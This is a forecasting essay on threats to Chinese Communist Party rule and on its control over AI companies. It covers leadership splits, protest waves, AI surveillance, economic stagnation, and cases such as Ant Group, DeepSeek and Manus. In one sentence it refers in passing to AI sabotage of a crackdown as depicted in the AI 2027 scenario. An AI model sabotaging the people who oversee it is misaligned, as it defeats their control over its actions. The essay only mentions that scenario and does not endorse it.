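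Control of the data centres would then depend partly on where they were. Many large ones are in inland regions such as Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, where whoever commanded the local police and troops could occupy them or cut off their electricity. Both camps might have the best models, because engineers can copy the weights. The security services could divide too, because the paramilitary police, unlike the ordinary police, answer to the Central Military Commission. If that commission still had only two members, a quarrel between them could make it unclear which orders were valid.

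AI training would probably continue where managers felt safe and stop where they expected soldiers to arrive. Each camp would have reason to watch the other using AI that nobody had tested properly. Neither could reliably commit China to an agreement, though either might offer Washington one in return for recognition.

In an open split, each camp would want to expose the other's accidents, so more warnings about AI might become public, but fewer people would believe them. An engineer who told his own leaders to switch off a dangerous model would be asking them to give up an advantage while their rivals kept their copy, and they could easily mistake an honest warning for sabotage.

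Some quiet obstruction is almost certain in any scenario that lasts more than a year or two, but an open split is much less likely. The succession estimates assumed a 0.5 to 1 percent chance each year that rivals remove Xi. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010, and about half succeeded. If attempts in China succeeded at the same rate, the chance of one would be 1 to 2 percent a year, or 4 to 8 percent from 2027 to the end of 2030 and 9 to 17 percent by the end of 2035. The 0.5 to 1 percent figure is a guess, and the calculation assumes that Xi remains in office throughout.

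## Slow growth, protest and repression

Three times since Mao's death, protests critical of China's national leaders have spread to many cities. The student protests of late 1986 led to the removal of Hu Yaobang as general secretary, and those of 1989 led to the removal of Zhao Ziyang. Xi Jinping kept his job after the 2022 protests, but his government dropped zero-Covid, its best-known policy, within two weeks. The 2022 protests are probably the best guide to the next wave, because the same leader is still in charge and the police already had most of their present technology.

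### From unfinished flats to blank paper

China's property slump began after the government limited developers' borrowing in 2020. Many developers had been selling flats before building them and using the buyers' money to keep older projects going. Evergrande, the most indebted, defaulted in December 2021, and work stopped on building sites across the country. In the summer of 2022, buyers at more than 300 unfinished projects threatened to stop paying their mortgages. Censors deleted the lists of projects that buyers had compiled, and the government offered special loans to finish the flats.

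The authorities mixed force and concessions in Henan province too, where several small banks had frozen deposits. When depositors planned to protest in the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, officials turned the Covid health codes on their phones red, which barred them from trains and most buildings. City inspectors later counted 1,317 depositors with false red codes and punished five officials. On 10 July 2022 men in plain clothes beat protesters outside a branch of the central bank. The next day regulators announced that they would start repaying the smaller depositors.

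None of this grew into a national movement, since each group had its own developer or bank to blame. But the Covid controls gave people in every city the same complaint, about a policy closely tied to Xi. On 13 October a man hung banners on a Beijing bridge calling for elections and Xi's removal. On 24 November a high-rise fire killed ten people in Ürümqi, a western city that had been under lockdown for more than three months. Many people believed that the controls had stopped the victims from escaping, and Ürümqi residents marched the next day. Crowds then gathered to mourn in Shanghai, more than 3,000 kilometres away, where some called for Xi and the party to step down. Students held up blank sheets of paper in mourning and protest. *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (Weber, 2025) puts the number of protesters in the thousands and describes the protests as probably the largest against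 the government since 1989.

Videos of the fire and the vigils spread faster than censors could delete them. In *Social Media and Collective Action in China* (2024), Bei Qin, David Strömberg and Yanhui Wu used 13.2 billion posts to measure how closely cities were connected online, and found that earlier protests and strikes had spread along those connections despite censorship. Hardly any of the posts helped people to organise, so it was apparently enough for them to learn that others had protested.

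Police then filled the streets, searched phones for foreign apps and used location data to trace people who had attended the protests, holding some for months. But on 7 December the government ended most lockdowns and mass testing. It had already begun to relax the rules on 11 November, and the virus was spreading too fast for local officials to contain, so the protests probably affected the timing more than the decision. Hong Xiao and colleagues (2023) estimated that there were about 1.87 million excess deaths among people over 30 in the two months after this hasty reopening.

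Most Chinese protests target private companies or local government. In early data described in The Diplomat's *Grassroots Protests Are Frequent in Xi Jinping’s China* (2022), 64 percent were against private companies and 33 percent against local government. Protesters won some response, such as payment of unpaid wages or an official investigation, in at least 37 cases, and a quarter of the protests met with repression. The party can withstand thousands of such disputes a year by paying some groups and arresting others.

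### The economy in 2026

China's economy grew 4.6 percent in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *China’s economy grew 4.5% in Q3* (2026). Beijing's target for the year, 4.5 to 5 percent, is its lowest in decades. Exports rose 16.4 percent but retail sales only 1.1 percent. The Straits Times' *China’s Q3 growth narrowly beats forecasts* (2026) attributes much of the export boom to foreign demand for AI-related goods such as computers and data-centre equipment. A fall in AI investment abroad would therefore hurt China while its own households are spending little.

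The property slump has lasted more than five years. Property investment fell by almost 22 percent in the first ten months of 2026, and analysts cited in The Business Times' *China home price slump drags on despite latest stimulus push* expect sales of new homes to keep falling through 2029. Total investment in buildings, equipment and other fixed assets fell 7.2 percent in the nine months to September, according to The Free Press Journal's *China GDP Growth Beats Estimates At 4.5% In Jul-Sep Quarter* (2026). The official growth rate may be too high, given that investment is shrinking and retail sales are barely growing. The American research firm Rhodium Group estimated growth in 2024 at 2.4 to 2.8 percent, about half the official figure of 5 percent.

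Unemployment is mostly a problem of the young. In October 2026 the urban rate was 5.1 percent overall and 3.9 percent for people aged 30 to 59, according to Xinhua's *China's job market remains stable, urban unemployment rate continues to fall* (2026). For those aged 16 to 24, excluding students, it was 17.2 percent, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *兩連降！大陸10月青年失業率降至17.2%* (2026). The youth rate had reached 18.9 percent in August, after 12.7 million students graduated. That equalled the figure for August 2025, according to Milliyet's *Çin'de genç işsizlik oranı eylülde azaldı* (2026), although Cheng's *China’s Youth Unemployment Hits Record High* (2026) reported it as a record. An older method that included students gave 21.3 percent in 2023, after which the government suspended the figures.

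Even the older method left out people who had given up looking for work. Zhang Dandan, an economist at Peking University, estimated in 2023 that youth unemployment could have been as high as 46.5 percent that March if the rate had included everyone who was neither studying nor seeking work. Many of these young people live with their parents, most of whom still have jobs. This makes unemployment easier to bear and may also make it easier for officials to overlook.

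### How to count a protest in China

China publishes no regular count of protests. The best substitute is the *China Dissent Monitor* (2026) from Freedom House, an American organisation that campaigns for democracy. It collects cases from news reports, civil society groups and Chinese social media, where an algorithm helps find posts about protests. It focuses on groups acting in public places but includes some online and individual dissent.

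Freedom House counted 5,343 protest events in China in 2025, 44 percent more than in 2024. 聯合新聞網's *自由之家：中國第3季爆發近千起抗議事件* (2026) reports that it counted 948 in the third quarter of 2026. Freedom House's count for the same quarter of 2025 was 1,392. Workers led 44 percent of the 2026 protests and homeowners led 27 percent.

Freedom House counted 45 percent fewer protests in the second quarter of 2026 than a year before, but censorship may explain the fall. In February, the internet regulator told platforms to remove content that "incites negative feelings", and Freedom House estimates that from March to June, posts about protests on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, ran at half their level in the year before the campaign. If Freedom House found every case through Douyin, halving the posts would have halved the count, so a fall of only 45 percent would mean that protests really rose by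 about 10 percent. If it found only half the cases that way, censorship would have cut the count by 25 percent, and protests would really have fallen by about 27 percent. It is therefore unclear from the data whether protests rose or fell.

Freedom House estimates that there are about 100,000 collective protests a year, of which it recorded about one in twenty in 2025. People inside China who try to document the rest take risks. According to the organisation Human Rights in China, Guangzhou police detained the citizen journalist Xiao Wu in September 2026 over a report on labour disputes.

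The database is more useful for showing what people protest about. In 2023 most homeowner protests were about developers, but by the spring of 2026, 55 percent were about the companies that manage finished buildings. Protests by small businesses have also risen, with 62 percent of the 358 recorded cases coming in the latest 18 months. These disputes are unlikely to merge because the developers, landlords and malls involved are mostly local.

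Anger over a single victim can spread quickly. Freedom House has found at least 30 cases since 2024 in which hundreds of people gathered after someone was harmed. In August 2025, police in Jiangyou, Sichuan province, broke up a protest over the bullying of a teenage girl, and thousands came out that evening, some chanting for democracy. In June 2026, a small protest in Chongqing about cruelty to cats and dogs grew after police detained some participants, and it lasted four days.

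### Pessimism and hidden opposition

Surveys also suggest that people have become less satisfied. *Getting Ahead in Today's China* (2025), by Michael Alisky, Scott Rozelle and Martin King Whyte, compared national surveys from 2004, 2009, 2014 and 2023. The first three were face-to-face, with about 2,500 to 3,300 people each. In 2014, about 77 percent said their families were better off than five years earlier, but by 2023 this had fallen to 39 percent. The share who believed that effort is always rewarded fell from about 62 percent in 2004 to 28 percent in 2023. People had become more likely to blame poverty on unequal opportunities and an unfair economic system than on a lack of ability.

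The 2023 survey was conducted online soon after the lockdowns, so part of the drop may reflect the method or an unusually bad few years, but it is probably too large for either to explain entirely. The drop also undermines a common reason for optimism about the party, that people will accept inequality as long as they expect to get ahead.

These questions were about money, which people can discuss fairly safely. Direct questions about the party are much less reliable because of preference falsification, in which people hide their real views. Researchers can reduce this problem with a list experiment. They show one random group three harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. Another group sees the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the Communist Party". If the first group agrees with 1.8 statements on average and the second with 2.4, the difference of 0.6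 implies that 60 percent support the party, though nobody has revealed their own answer.

Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used this method in two 2020 online surveys of about 2,000 people each (*Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, 2024). When asked directly, more than 90 percent said they supported the party. In the list experiments, support was between 50 and 70 percent, and fear of repression seemed to keep about 40 percent of people from joining protests against the regime. Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg (2019) had found in four list experiments that direct questions overstated support for the regime by about 25 percentage points.

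List experiments are imprecise, however. With 1,000 people in each group and answers that typically vary by about one statement, the margin of error is roughly 9 percentage points either way. Some respondents also count carelessly when the list is longer. Graeme Blair, Alexander Coppock and Margaret Moor (2020) reviewed three decades of list experiments and found that dishonesty on sensitive questions typically shifted results by less than 10 percentage points, so the effects estimated in China are unusually large. Still, a party that only 60 percent of people really supported would be more popular than many elected governments. It would have more to fear from the other 40 percent than an elected government would, because they could not vote it out and it would have to suppress them by force.

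### Ten people and one small change

Even a survey that measured opposition perfectly couldn't predict when people would act on it. The economist Timur Kuran explained why in *Now Out of Never* (1991), his study of why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many participants.

Kuran assumes that each person has a threshold, the share of the population that must already be protesting before he will join. The threshold is low for someone who hates the government and fears little, and high for someone who supports it or has much to lose. In a group of ten people with thresholds of 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 percent, the person with a threshold of 0 protests alone. He is 10 percent of the group, but the next two people need 20 percent, so they and everyone else stay at home.

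If the second person's threshold falls from 20 to 10 percent, perhaps because her brother has lost his job, one protester is enough to bring her out. Two protesters make 20 percent, so the third person joins, which makes 30 percent and brings out the fourth. This continues until nine of the ten are in the street and only the person with a threshold of 100 percent stays at home.

Average discontent would have been similar in the two groups, since nine of the ten people felt the same in both. A small change does not always have a large effect. If the third person's threshold had been 30 percent, the protest would have stopped at two people. Whether one person's grievance matters depends on everyone else's thresholds, which people hide from the police and may not know themselves. It would have been hard to predict that the 1,317 red codes in Zhengzhou would lead to a local scandal and the ten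 deaths in Ürümqi to a national movement.

Kuran's model also explains why censors care so much about pictures of crowds. People decide whether to join a protest based on how many protesters they think there are. If censors hid half the protesters, the second person in the new group would think only 5 percent were out and would stay at home. Police can instead bring more people out, as in Chongqing, by making them more angry than afraid.

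China has had three national waves of protest in the 50 years since 1976, which gives a crude rate of 6 percent a year. At that rate, there is a 22 percent chance of another by the end of 2030 and a 43 percent chance by the end of 2035. With only three cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 18 percent a year. These are the chances of a protest wave, not of the party losing power, and most such waves would leave it in place.

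### Recessions and ruling parties

Economic trouble makes regime change more likely on average. In *Do Output Contractions Trigger Democratic Change?* (2010), Paul Burke and Andrew Leigh studied 154 countries between 1963 and 2007. Because political trouble can also damage an economy, they looked at changes in growth caused by the weather or commodity prices. They found that slower growth made a move towards democracy more likely in the short run, especially when bad weather had caused the economy to shrink.

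Party regimes are harder to bring down through economic decline. Geddes found them noticeably less stable when income fell by about 3 percent a year, and China's official growth rate would have to drop by more than 7 percentage points to reach that level. Ora John Reuter and Jennifer Gandhi, in *Economic Performance and Elite Defection from Hegemonic Parties* (2011), examined 227 elections between 1946 and 2004 in countries where a dominant party allowed others to compete. Falling incomes made senior figures more likely to leave the ruling party and run against it, an option that members of China's Politburo lack because China holds no such elections.

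A deep recession endangers a ruling party, but some parties survive one and others lose power without one. Cuba's economy shrank by about a third between 1989 and 1993, and its Communist Party survived. Malaysia's ruling coalition survived a contraction of about 7 percent in 1998. In Indonesia that year, output fell by about 13 percent and President Suharto, who had ruled for three decades with the help of both an army and a party, resigned after riots and protests. Mexico's ruling party survived a severe recession in 1995 but lost the presidency in 2000, when the economy was growing well.

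Even without a recession, growth of 2 percent could leave the Chinese Communist Party with less money to buy off protesters, and so push it to rely more on the police.

### Facial recognition and unrest

The best test of whether AI helps the Chinese police is *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. They took 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports and matched them by place and date with almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Local governments bought more facial-recognition AI in the quarter after unrest. To check that unrest was the cause, they used local weather, which affects whether people go out to protest but has little direct effect on police budgets.

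The purchases seem to have reduced protest. Fine weather normally brings more protest, but the increase was smaller in places that had bought more of the technology. In the two years after winning a government contract, the companies selling it produced about 49 percent more software than before, including products for private customers. Unrest can therefore speed up some Chinese AI development, at least in areas the police want to pay for.

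This research relies on news reports to measure protests, which is a weakness. A local government that buys more cameras may also get better at keeping protests out of the news, which would make the cameras look more effective than they are. The study also ends before November 2022, when people in China protested despite some of the heaviest surveillance in the world.

Surveillance may have led the Chinese government to offer people less in return for keeping quiet. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu Xu, 2021) found that an earlier Chinese digital surveillance programme led local governments to spend more on security, arrest more activists and provide fewer public goods. When a government can identify its opponents, it can arrest a few people instead of spending money to keep almost everyone fairly content.

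Newer systems could take this further. Weber counts about 700 million surveillance cameras, one for every two citizens, and describes language models that search hundreds of thousands of video feeds for a person in a green hoodie. He also suggests that AI agents could one day cancel a dissident's travel bookings or stop her car from starting. In *Why DeepSeek Is So Dangerous*, Weber (2025) argues that cheap models will probably help the party stay in power longer. When he wrote, police robots could identify suspicious behaviour but not arrest anyone. But cameras and drones are reaching remote places. A Tibet Watch study summarised by HRIC (2026) used police tenders to identify 12 contracts for drone equipment in Tibet, worth about 24.8 million yuan, and found drones in areas with a history of protest.

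AI could weaken the safety in numbers that Kuran's model depends on. If police can identify 100 people in a crowd of 10,000, each protester has a 1 percent risk of being identified. If cameras and phone records identify 8,000 of them within a week, joining a large crowd is hardly safer than joining a small one. But the police would still have to deal with 8,000 people, many of them students with worried parents, and mass arrests could bring out more protesters.

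### What the cameras miss

Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace warn in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI could mislead autocrats. Democracies learn about their mistakes from elections, courts and a free press. An autocrat who relies on AI gets predictions based on what frightened people are willing to say and do, and may trust them because they seem scientific.

Suppose 30 percent of a city's residents are angry and one in ten of those complains online. A system that reads their posts detects anger in 3 percent of the population. Police then start punishing people who complain. The share of residents who are angry rises to 40 percent, but only one in thirty of those now complains online. The system detects anger in only 1.3 percent of the population, so an official in Beijing would conclude that repression is working.

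Suppressing small protests could do similar damage. Peter Lorentzen argued in *Regularizing Rioting* (2013) that the party had good reason to tolerate them, because they revealed which local officials were corrupt and which groups were desperate. If an automated system prevents wage protests, the central government may never learn that a whole industry has stopped paying its workers.

Weber argues the opposite about some kinds of information, because cameras and sensors can show Beijing a riot that a mayor would have hidden to protect his career. That is probably right for events, but footage of a crowd doesn't show how many people at home would like to join it. In 2024 the authorities watched for weeks as students in Henan cycled from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng at night for fun. Officials had apparently seen no problem, but they suddenly banned the rides after they grew to tens of thousands of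 people. They had misjudged what the students would do next, even with all the footage they needed.

Better surveillance could also make people less forgiving of the central government. Chinese citizens often blame local officials and assume that the centre would help if it knew. Weber points out that this excuse disappears if Beijing can see every street. AI will probably make scattered protests rarer and their organisers easier to find, but leave leaders less prepared for any national wave that still occurs. It could either raise or lower the overall chance of such a wave.

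### A branch with stagnation alone

Suppose growth falls to about 2 percent by 2029 and stays there, while AI helps businesses without replacing many workers. Home prices keep sliding, and poorer cities pay teachers and builders late. Protests over wages, fees and pensions become common enough that most people know somebody who has taken part. Local officials pay the largest groups and arrest the organisers of the rest. The thousands of disputes would probably stay separate, though a national wave of protest might start if Beijing imposed the same loss on everyone at once, for example by cutting pensions.

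Slow growth would hardly hold back the leading AI companies. They need chips more than consumer spending, and Beijing would probably keep funding one of the few industries still growing. Poorer provinces would be less able to subsidise data centres or the power lines to them. More engineers would work on surveillance, because the police would be among the most reliable customers.

Control over AI would stay where it was, though the security ministries would have a larger say in what companies built. The leader could still sign an agreement and enforce it. Discontent at home might make him warier of compromise, as MERICS expects, but China relies heavily on exports and would also have something to gain from a deal. Foreign governments could offer lower tariffs in return for limits on AI, though they would have less to offer if exports of that AI were keeping Chinese factories open.

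### A branch with rapid job loss

Suppose that, in the same weak economy, AI becomes able to do most office work in 2029 and Chinese companies cut 38 million jobs over three years. That is about 8 percent of the roughly 470 million jobs in China's towns and cities. If nobody found other work, urban unemployment would rise from about 5 percent to 13 percent.

China has survived mass layoffs before, when state companies cut about 28 million workers between 1998 and 2003. In 2002 tens of thousands of them protested in the northeastern cities of Daqing and Liaoyang. The authorities paid some of the money owed and jailed two of the Liaoyang leaders, and the protests did not spread far. But the economy was growing at 8 percent or more, and private companies were hiring. Many of the workers were also middle-aged and depended on a single factory, whereas office workers who lost their jobs to AI would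 be younger, better connected and spread across every large city.

The government has started to prepare. In October 2026 it issued guidelines with 18 tasks, including a system for assessing the risks of AI to employment, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026). *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?* (Rai, 2026) describes an "unemployment buffer period" in which companies adopting AI at scale should warn workers early and help them retrain. The guidelines also call for caution in labour-intensive industries. Zhang Dandan, the economist who made the 46.5 percent estimate, sees this as an important change because until now technology advanced first and the labour market had to adapt (El Balad, *قواعد جديدة تهدف إلى جعل نمو الذكاء الاصطناعي داعما لفرص العمل*). But the guidelines mostly encourage companies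 rather than compel them, and a company whose rivals have already replaced their staff will find it hard to wait.

A wave of protest might begin in the autumn of 2030, when a young accountant kills herself after her bank replaces her whole department with AI systems. Former colleagues hold a vigil, police detain a dozen of them, and several hundred people come the next night. Within a week there are vigils in twenty cities, because offices in all of them have brought in the same systems. Police software had rated the risk of unrest as low because online complaints had been falling for a year.

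As in 2022, the party would probably trace the organisers of the protests and give way on the policy that caused them. It could ban layoffs caused by AI and order companies to take some systems out of use. A hasty order could harm hospitals or power companies that had already let go of the people who knew how to work without AI. If the protests continued, someone would have to decide whether to use troops, the question that divided the leadership in 1989. If a few commanders refused to act, the crackdown would go badly even without the AI sabotage depicted in AI 2027.

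Chinese AI research would probably continue at nearly the same pace, while ordinary businesses adopted AI much more slowly. Companies would lose some freedom, and the ministries for employment and security would gain a veto over products. A longer wave of protest might slow research too, if the leadership decided to blame the AI companies.

Unrest might make Beijing want an international agreement more than it would in any branch without unrest. If Beijing forbade companies to replace workers, China would lose exports to countries that allowed it, so Beijing would have reason to ask those countries to slow down too. Chinese workers would support such limits, making it harder for a new leader to abandon them. But Beijing would be unlikely to accept inspections of the models its police used to watch workers.

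The chance of a protest wave would depend on how fast jobs disappeared and how much of the gain reached the people who lost them. Doubling the historical rate to 12 percent a year would give a 40 percent chance over four years. The doubling is a guess, and it could be too high if unemployment pay were generous.

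## The party and China's AI companies

Private companies in China would probably obey an order to stop replacing workers with AI. Since 2020 the party-state has stopped what would have been the largest share sale in history, made leading AI researchers ask permission to travel, and forced Meta to give up a company based in Singapore. But it leaves companies a good deal of freedom over research. In 2026 DeepSeek, the country's most valuable AI start-up, took billions from state investors and gave almost none of them a vote.

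### Ant Group

Ant Group, which runs the payment app Alipay, planned to raise more than $34 billion in November 2020 by selling shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong. Jack Ma, who founded Alibaba and controlled Ant, told a conference in Shanghai on 24 October that Chinese banks had a pawnshop mentality and that regulation was holding back innovation. Four financial regulators summoned him on 2 November. The next day, two days before trading was due to begin, the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Xi had made the decision himself.

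Ma's speech probably explains the timing, but the regulators also had a financial reason to act. Ant had arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer loans, and banks had supplied about 98 percent of the money. On a loan of 10,000 yuan, Ant risked about 200 yuan of its own money. Draft rules published on 2 November would have required Ant to put up 3,000.

The campaign soon spread beyond finance. Regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices, investigated the ride-hailing company Didi just after it listed in New York, and wiped out most of the for-profit tutoring industry. Alibaba's shares lost about four-fifths of their value between October 2020 and October 2022, though Covid and American threats to delist Chinese companies contributed. In January 2023 Ma gave up control of Ant, and regulators largely closed the case that July with a fine of 7.1 billion yuan.

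The party blocked Ant's share sale, changed the rules and waited for Jack Ma to give up voting control of the company. It never nationalised Ant or Alibaba. The crackdown may have held back Chinese AI, since Chinese companies were well behind when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. But the lag may have had other causes, because ChatGPT also surprised Google, which had faced no similar crackdown.

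### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou, became a national champion, a company the state favours and expects to serve national goals. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with the premier on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released its R1 model. Four weeks later, he and Jack Ma were among the entrepreneurs who met Xi. GZERO Media (2025) reported that Xi urged AI leaders to keep a "sense of national duty".

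Closer supervision soon followed. In March 2025 Osawa and Liu, in *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded*, reported that company executives had restricted some researchers' foreign travel and that the Zhejiang provincial government was screening investors before they could meet the company's leaders. It was unclear whether the travel limits came from the company or the authorities, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*. By May 2026 government agencies had begun to require leading AI staff at private companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, to get approval before going abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. In September the requirement began to apply to the spouses and children of some executives, according to 정 (2026)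 in *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한*. All these accounts rely on unnamed sources.

Liang kept control of the company itself. When DeepSeek first took outside money, in June 2026, most investors had to go through a limited partnership that he managed, an arrangement in which one partner makes the decisions and the others supply money. The government's national AI fund, which at one point was expected to lead the round, invested about $150 million directly, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reported that the fund kept its voting rights. But at a valuation of more than $50 billion, $150 million buys less than 0.3 percent of the company.

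A second round in the autumn raised 105.5 billion yuan, about $16 billion. State investors supplied about 27 percent of it, compared with 2 percent of the first round, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). These state investors include the state telephone companies China Mobile and China Telecom. None of the round's 31 investors has a vote, according to 郑's *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (2026). The 31 hold 17.3 percent of DeepSeek through a partnership, so the state's share of the round is about 4.7 percent of the company. Some other state investors stayed out because they disliked the structure, according to 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*.

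Liang may have less freedom if DeepSeek sells shares to the public. The company has hired a state-linked brokerage to prepare a listing in Shanghai, and the authorities could stop the sale at the last moment, as they did with Ant's.

### Manus

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Its founders started the company in China, moved it to Singapore in 2025 and closed its Chinese services. On 29 December Meta announced that it was buying Manus. Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) put the price at about $2 billion. OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reported that Meta promised no Chinese owners would remain.

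China's commerce ministry announced a review of Meta's purchase of Manus on 8 January 2026. In March officials called Manus's two founders to Beijing for meetings and then barred them from leaving the country, according to Reuters reporting cited by Quartz (2026). On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, banned the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. Zhou (2026), a Beijing lawyer, writes in *The Meta-Manus deal* that this was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign purchase in Chinese AI under review rules from 2021.

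By then Meta had built the technology into its own systems and the sellers had been paid, according to The Decoder's *Meta scrambles to unwind Manus deal as Beijing's deadline looms*. Tencent and other early investors nevertheless bought the company back, as 财新网's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026) reported in August. Manus resumed independent operations on 1 September and was soon hiring people to develop products for China. By October it had $500 million in new funding, according to Yu's *Manus returns to China's AI agent race with US$500 million reset* (2026).

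Much of Beijing's leverage probably came from having the founders inside China and from investors such as Tencent, which had far more to lose in China than Manus was worth. Beijing also told Meta to remove any transferred data and technology from its systems, but it could not remove what Meta's engineers had learned. Such an order would work even less well for a company whose main asset was a frontier model, since someone could have kept a copy of the weights.

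### What the party can compel

Party organisations inside private companies have no formal vote, but they can pass on instructions, report what they see and pressure employees who are party members.

Chinese state bodies hold small stakes with special rights, often called golden shares, in some technology companies. In 2021 a company partly owned by a fund under the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese unit and received one of its three board seats. State bodies have taken similar stakes in the social network Weibo and in an Alibaba unit. A state director learns the company's plans and can object to them, but with one vote in three can't order a training run, and can stop one only if the company's articles grant a veto.

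The Cyberspace Administration also decides which AI models the public may use. Under rules from 2023, a company must register a chatbot and pass a security assessment before offering it in China. The administration registered 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 the year before, according to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. But the rules exempt research and internal use, so they don't cover a model that a company trains and runs only internally, as the most dangerous models in AI 2027 are at first.

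Control over chips is a stronger instrument, though Beijing can more easily use it to slow a company down than to speed it up. Donald Trump has said that Beijing won't let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips because "they want to develop their own", according to ACS's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*. But Beijing can't supply chips that China is unable to make. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's chips with official encouragement, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's for training. DeepSeek's V4 model, released in April 2026, runs on Huawei chips, but running a finished model is easier than training one.

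State funds can ask for almost anything in return for keeping a struggling company alive, but they have much less influence over a company that private investors are competing to finance. The national AI fund got a tiny stake in DeepSeek, and other state investors could buy shares only if they accepted having no vote.

Exit bans apply to people rather than companies. A State Council regulation in force since 15 September 2026 lets ministries stop citizens from leaving China if they have broken export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The lawyers Song and Guan note that a person's job or employer isn't enough by itself for a ban. The travel approvals of May 2026 reportedly depended on how important a person's work was, so they must rest on some other law or on informal pressure. A ban can keep researchers in the country, but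 it can't make them productive, and it gives ambitious engineers a reason to emigrate early in their careers.

The party has more influence over AI companies than its legal powers suggest, because every founder knows what happened to Jack Ma. Few would refuse a clear order from Xi, whatever the law said. The party is limited more by what its officials know than by the law. They can demand only what they know to ask for, and most of the people who understand the newest models work for the companies.

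### Bargaining and obedience

Research on Chinese politics offers two accounts of what happens after Beijing gives an order. One is known as fragmented authoritarianism. In *Policy Making in China* (1988), Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg studied energy decisions, including oil exploration and the Three Gorges Dam, and found that authority below the top leaders was divided among ministries and provinces. Because a ministry and a province have the same rank, neither can give the other a binding order, so a large project needed the agreement of everyone able to obstruct it.

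In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules that would have required AI developers to guarantee that all their models' training data and output were true and accurate. Scholars criticised the draft in print, and Baidu lobbied against it. Singer and Sheehan found that the final version, published in July, adopted many of the scholars' suggestions. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, was the second of seven bodies to sign it, which Singer and Sheehan interpreted as a sign of the commission's growing influence over AI.

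In *The State and Capitalism in China* (2023), Margaret Pearson, Meg Rithmire and Kellee Tsai argue that the state once intervened in the economy mainly to promote growth, but that under Xi the party's own security has come first. The party has extended its reach into private companies, the roles of state and private owners have blurred, and dealings with foreign capital have become political. They call the result party-state capitalism, and argue that it provokes foreign governments into treating every Chinese company as an arm of the party.

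The halting of Ant's listing and the order to undo the Manus purchase fit party-state capitalism, because leaders saw a threat and companies complied within days or months. The rules on chatbots fit the older account, which emphasizes bargaining. Officials and companies seem to bargain unless the leaders have a strong view, in which case they obey. An order to merge China's AI companies would probably involve both. No company would refuse openly, but ministries, provinces and companies could then spend a year arguing over where each company's chips should go.

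### Control and growth

Singer and Sheehan divide Chinese AI policy since 2017 into four periods. The state invested heavily and regulated little until early 2020, cracked down until late 2022, and then loosened control to help companies catch up with ChatGPT. The fourth period began with DeepSeek's success in early 2025. They argue that Beijing tightens control when it thinks Chinese technology and the economy are strong, and loosens it when both look weak. In 2025, for the first time, AI companies were strong while the economy was weak, so the pattern no longer gave a clear prediction.

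The pattern rests on only three changes, and one of them, the crackdown that began in 2020, doesn't fit very well. China's economy grew by just 2.3 percent that year, though it was recovering quickly by the time regulators stopped Ant's listing.

Later events suggest that a government can tighten its hold on AI companies without stopping their growth or repeating the crackdown of 2020. The new restrictions of 2026 mostly stop people, technology and ownership from leaving China. They hardly affect what companies build at home, and state investors have meanwhile put more money into DeepSeek. Tighter control may still do harm later if foreign investors stay away or talented students decide not to come home.

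Three changes in the eight years to 2025 is about 0.4 a year. If changes came at random at that rate, the chance of at least one between 2027 and the end of 2030 would be about 78 percent. The rate is very uncertain because it is based on so few changes, and Singer and Sheehan defined the periods in hindsight. Even so, a scenario in which Beijing treats its AI companies the same way for four years probably rests on an unlikely assumption.

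### The forecast of nationalisation

In AI 2027, China's AI companies begin merging into one collective in mid-2026. By November 2026 there was no public sign of this. DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax, Baidu and Xiaomi were still developing their own large models.

Their ownership also varies. Liang controls DeepSeek. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Xiaomi have public shareholders, many of them foreign, and Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. ByteDance and Moonshot are private. State funds hold stakes in several of these companies but run none of them.

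China has not pooled its AI researchers or computing power on the scale the scenario describes. Tencent invested 10 billion yuan in each of DeepSeek's funding rounds but kept its own AI teams. The government has been linking data centres across the country, but the arrangement is closer to a rental market for spare capacity than to a merger.

A secret project could exist, but one as large as the scenario's would be hard to hide. Well-known researchers would stop publishing, products would stall, and thousands of chips would change hands. Reporters found out about the travel approvals, a much smaller and quieter measure.

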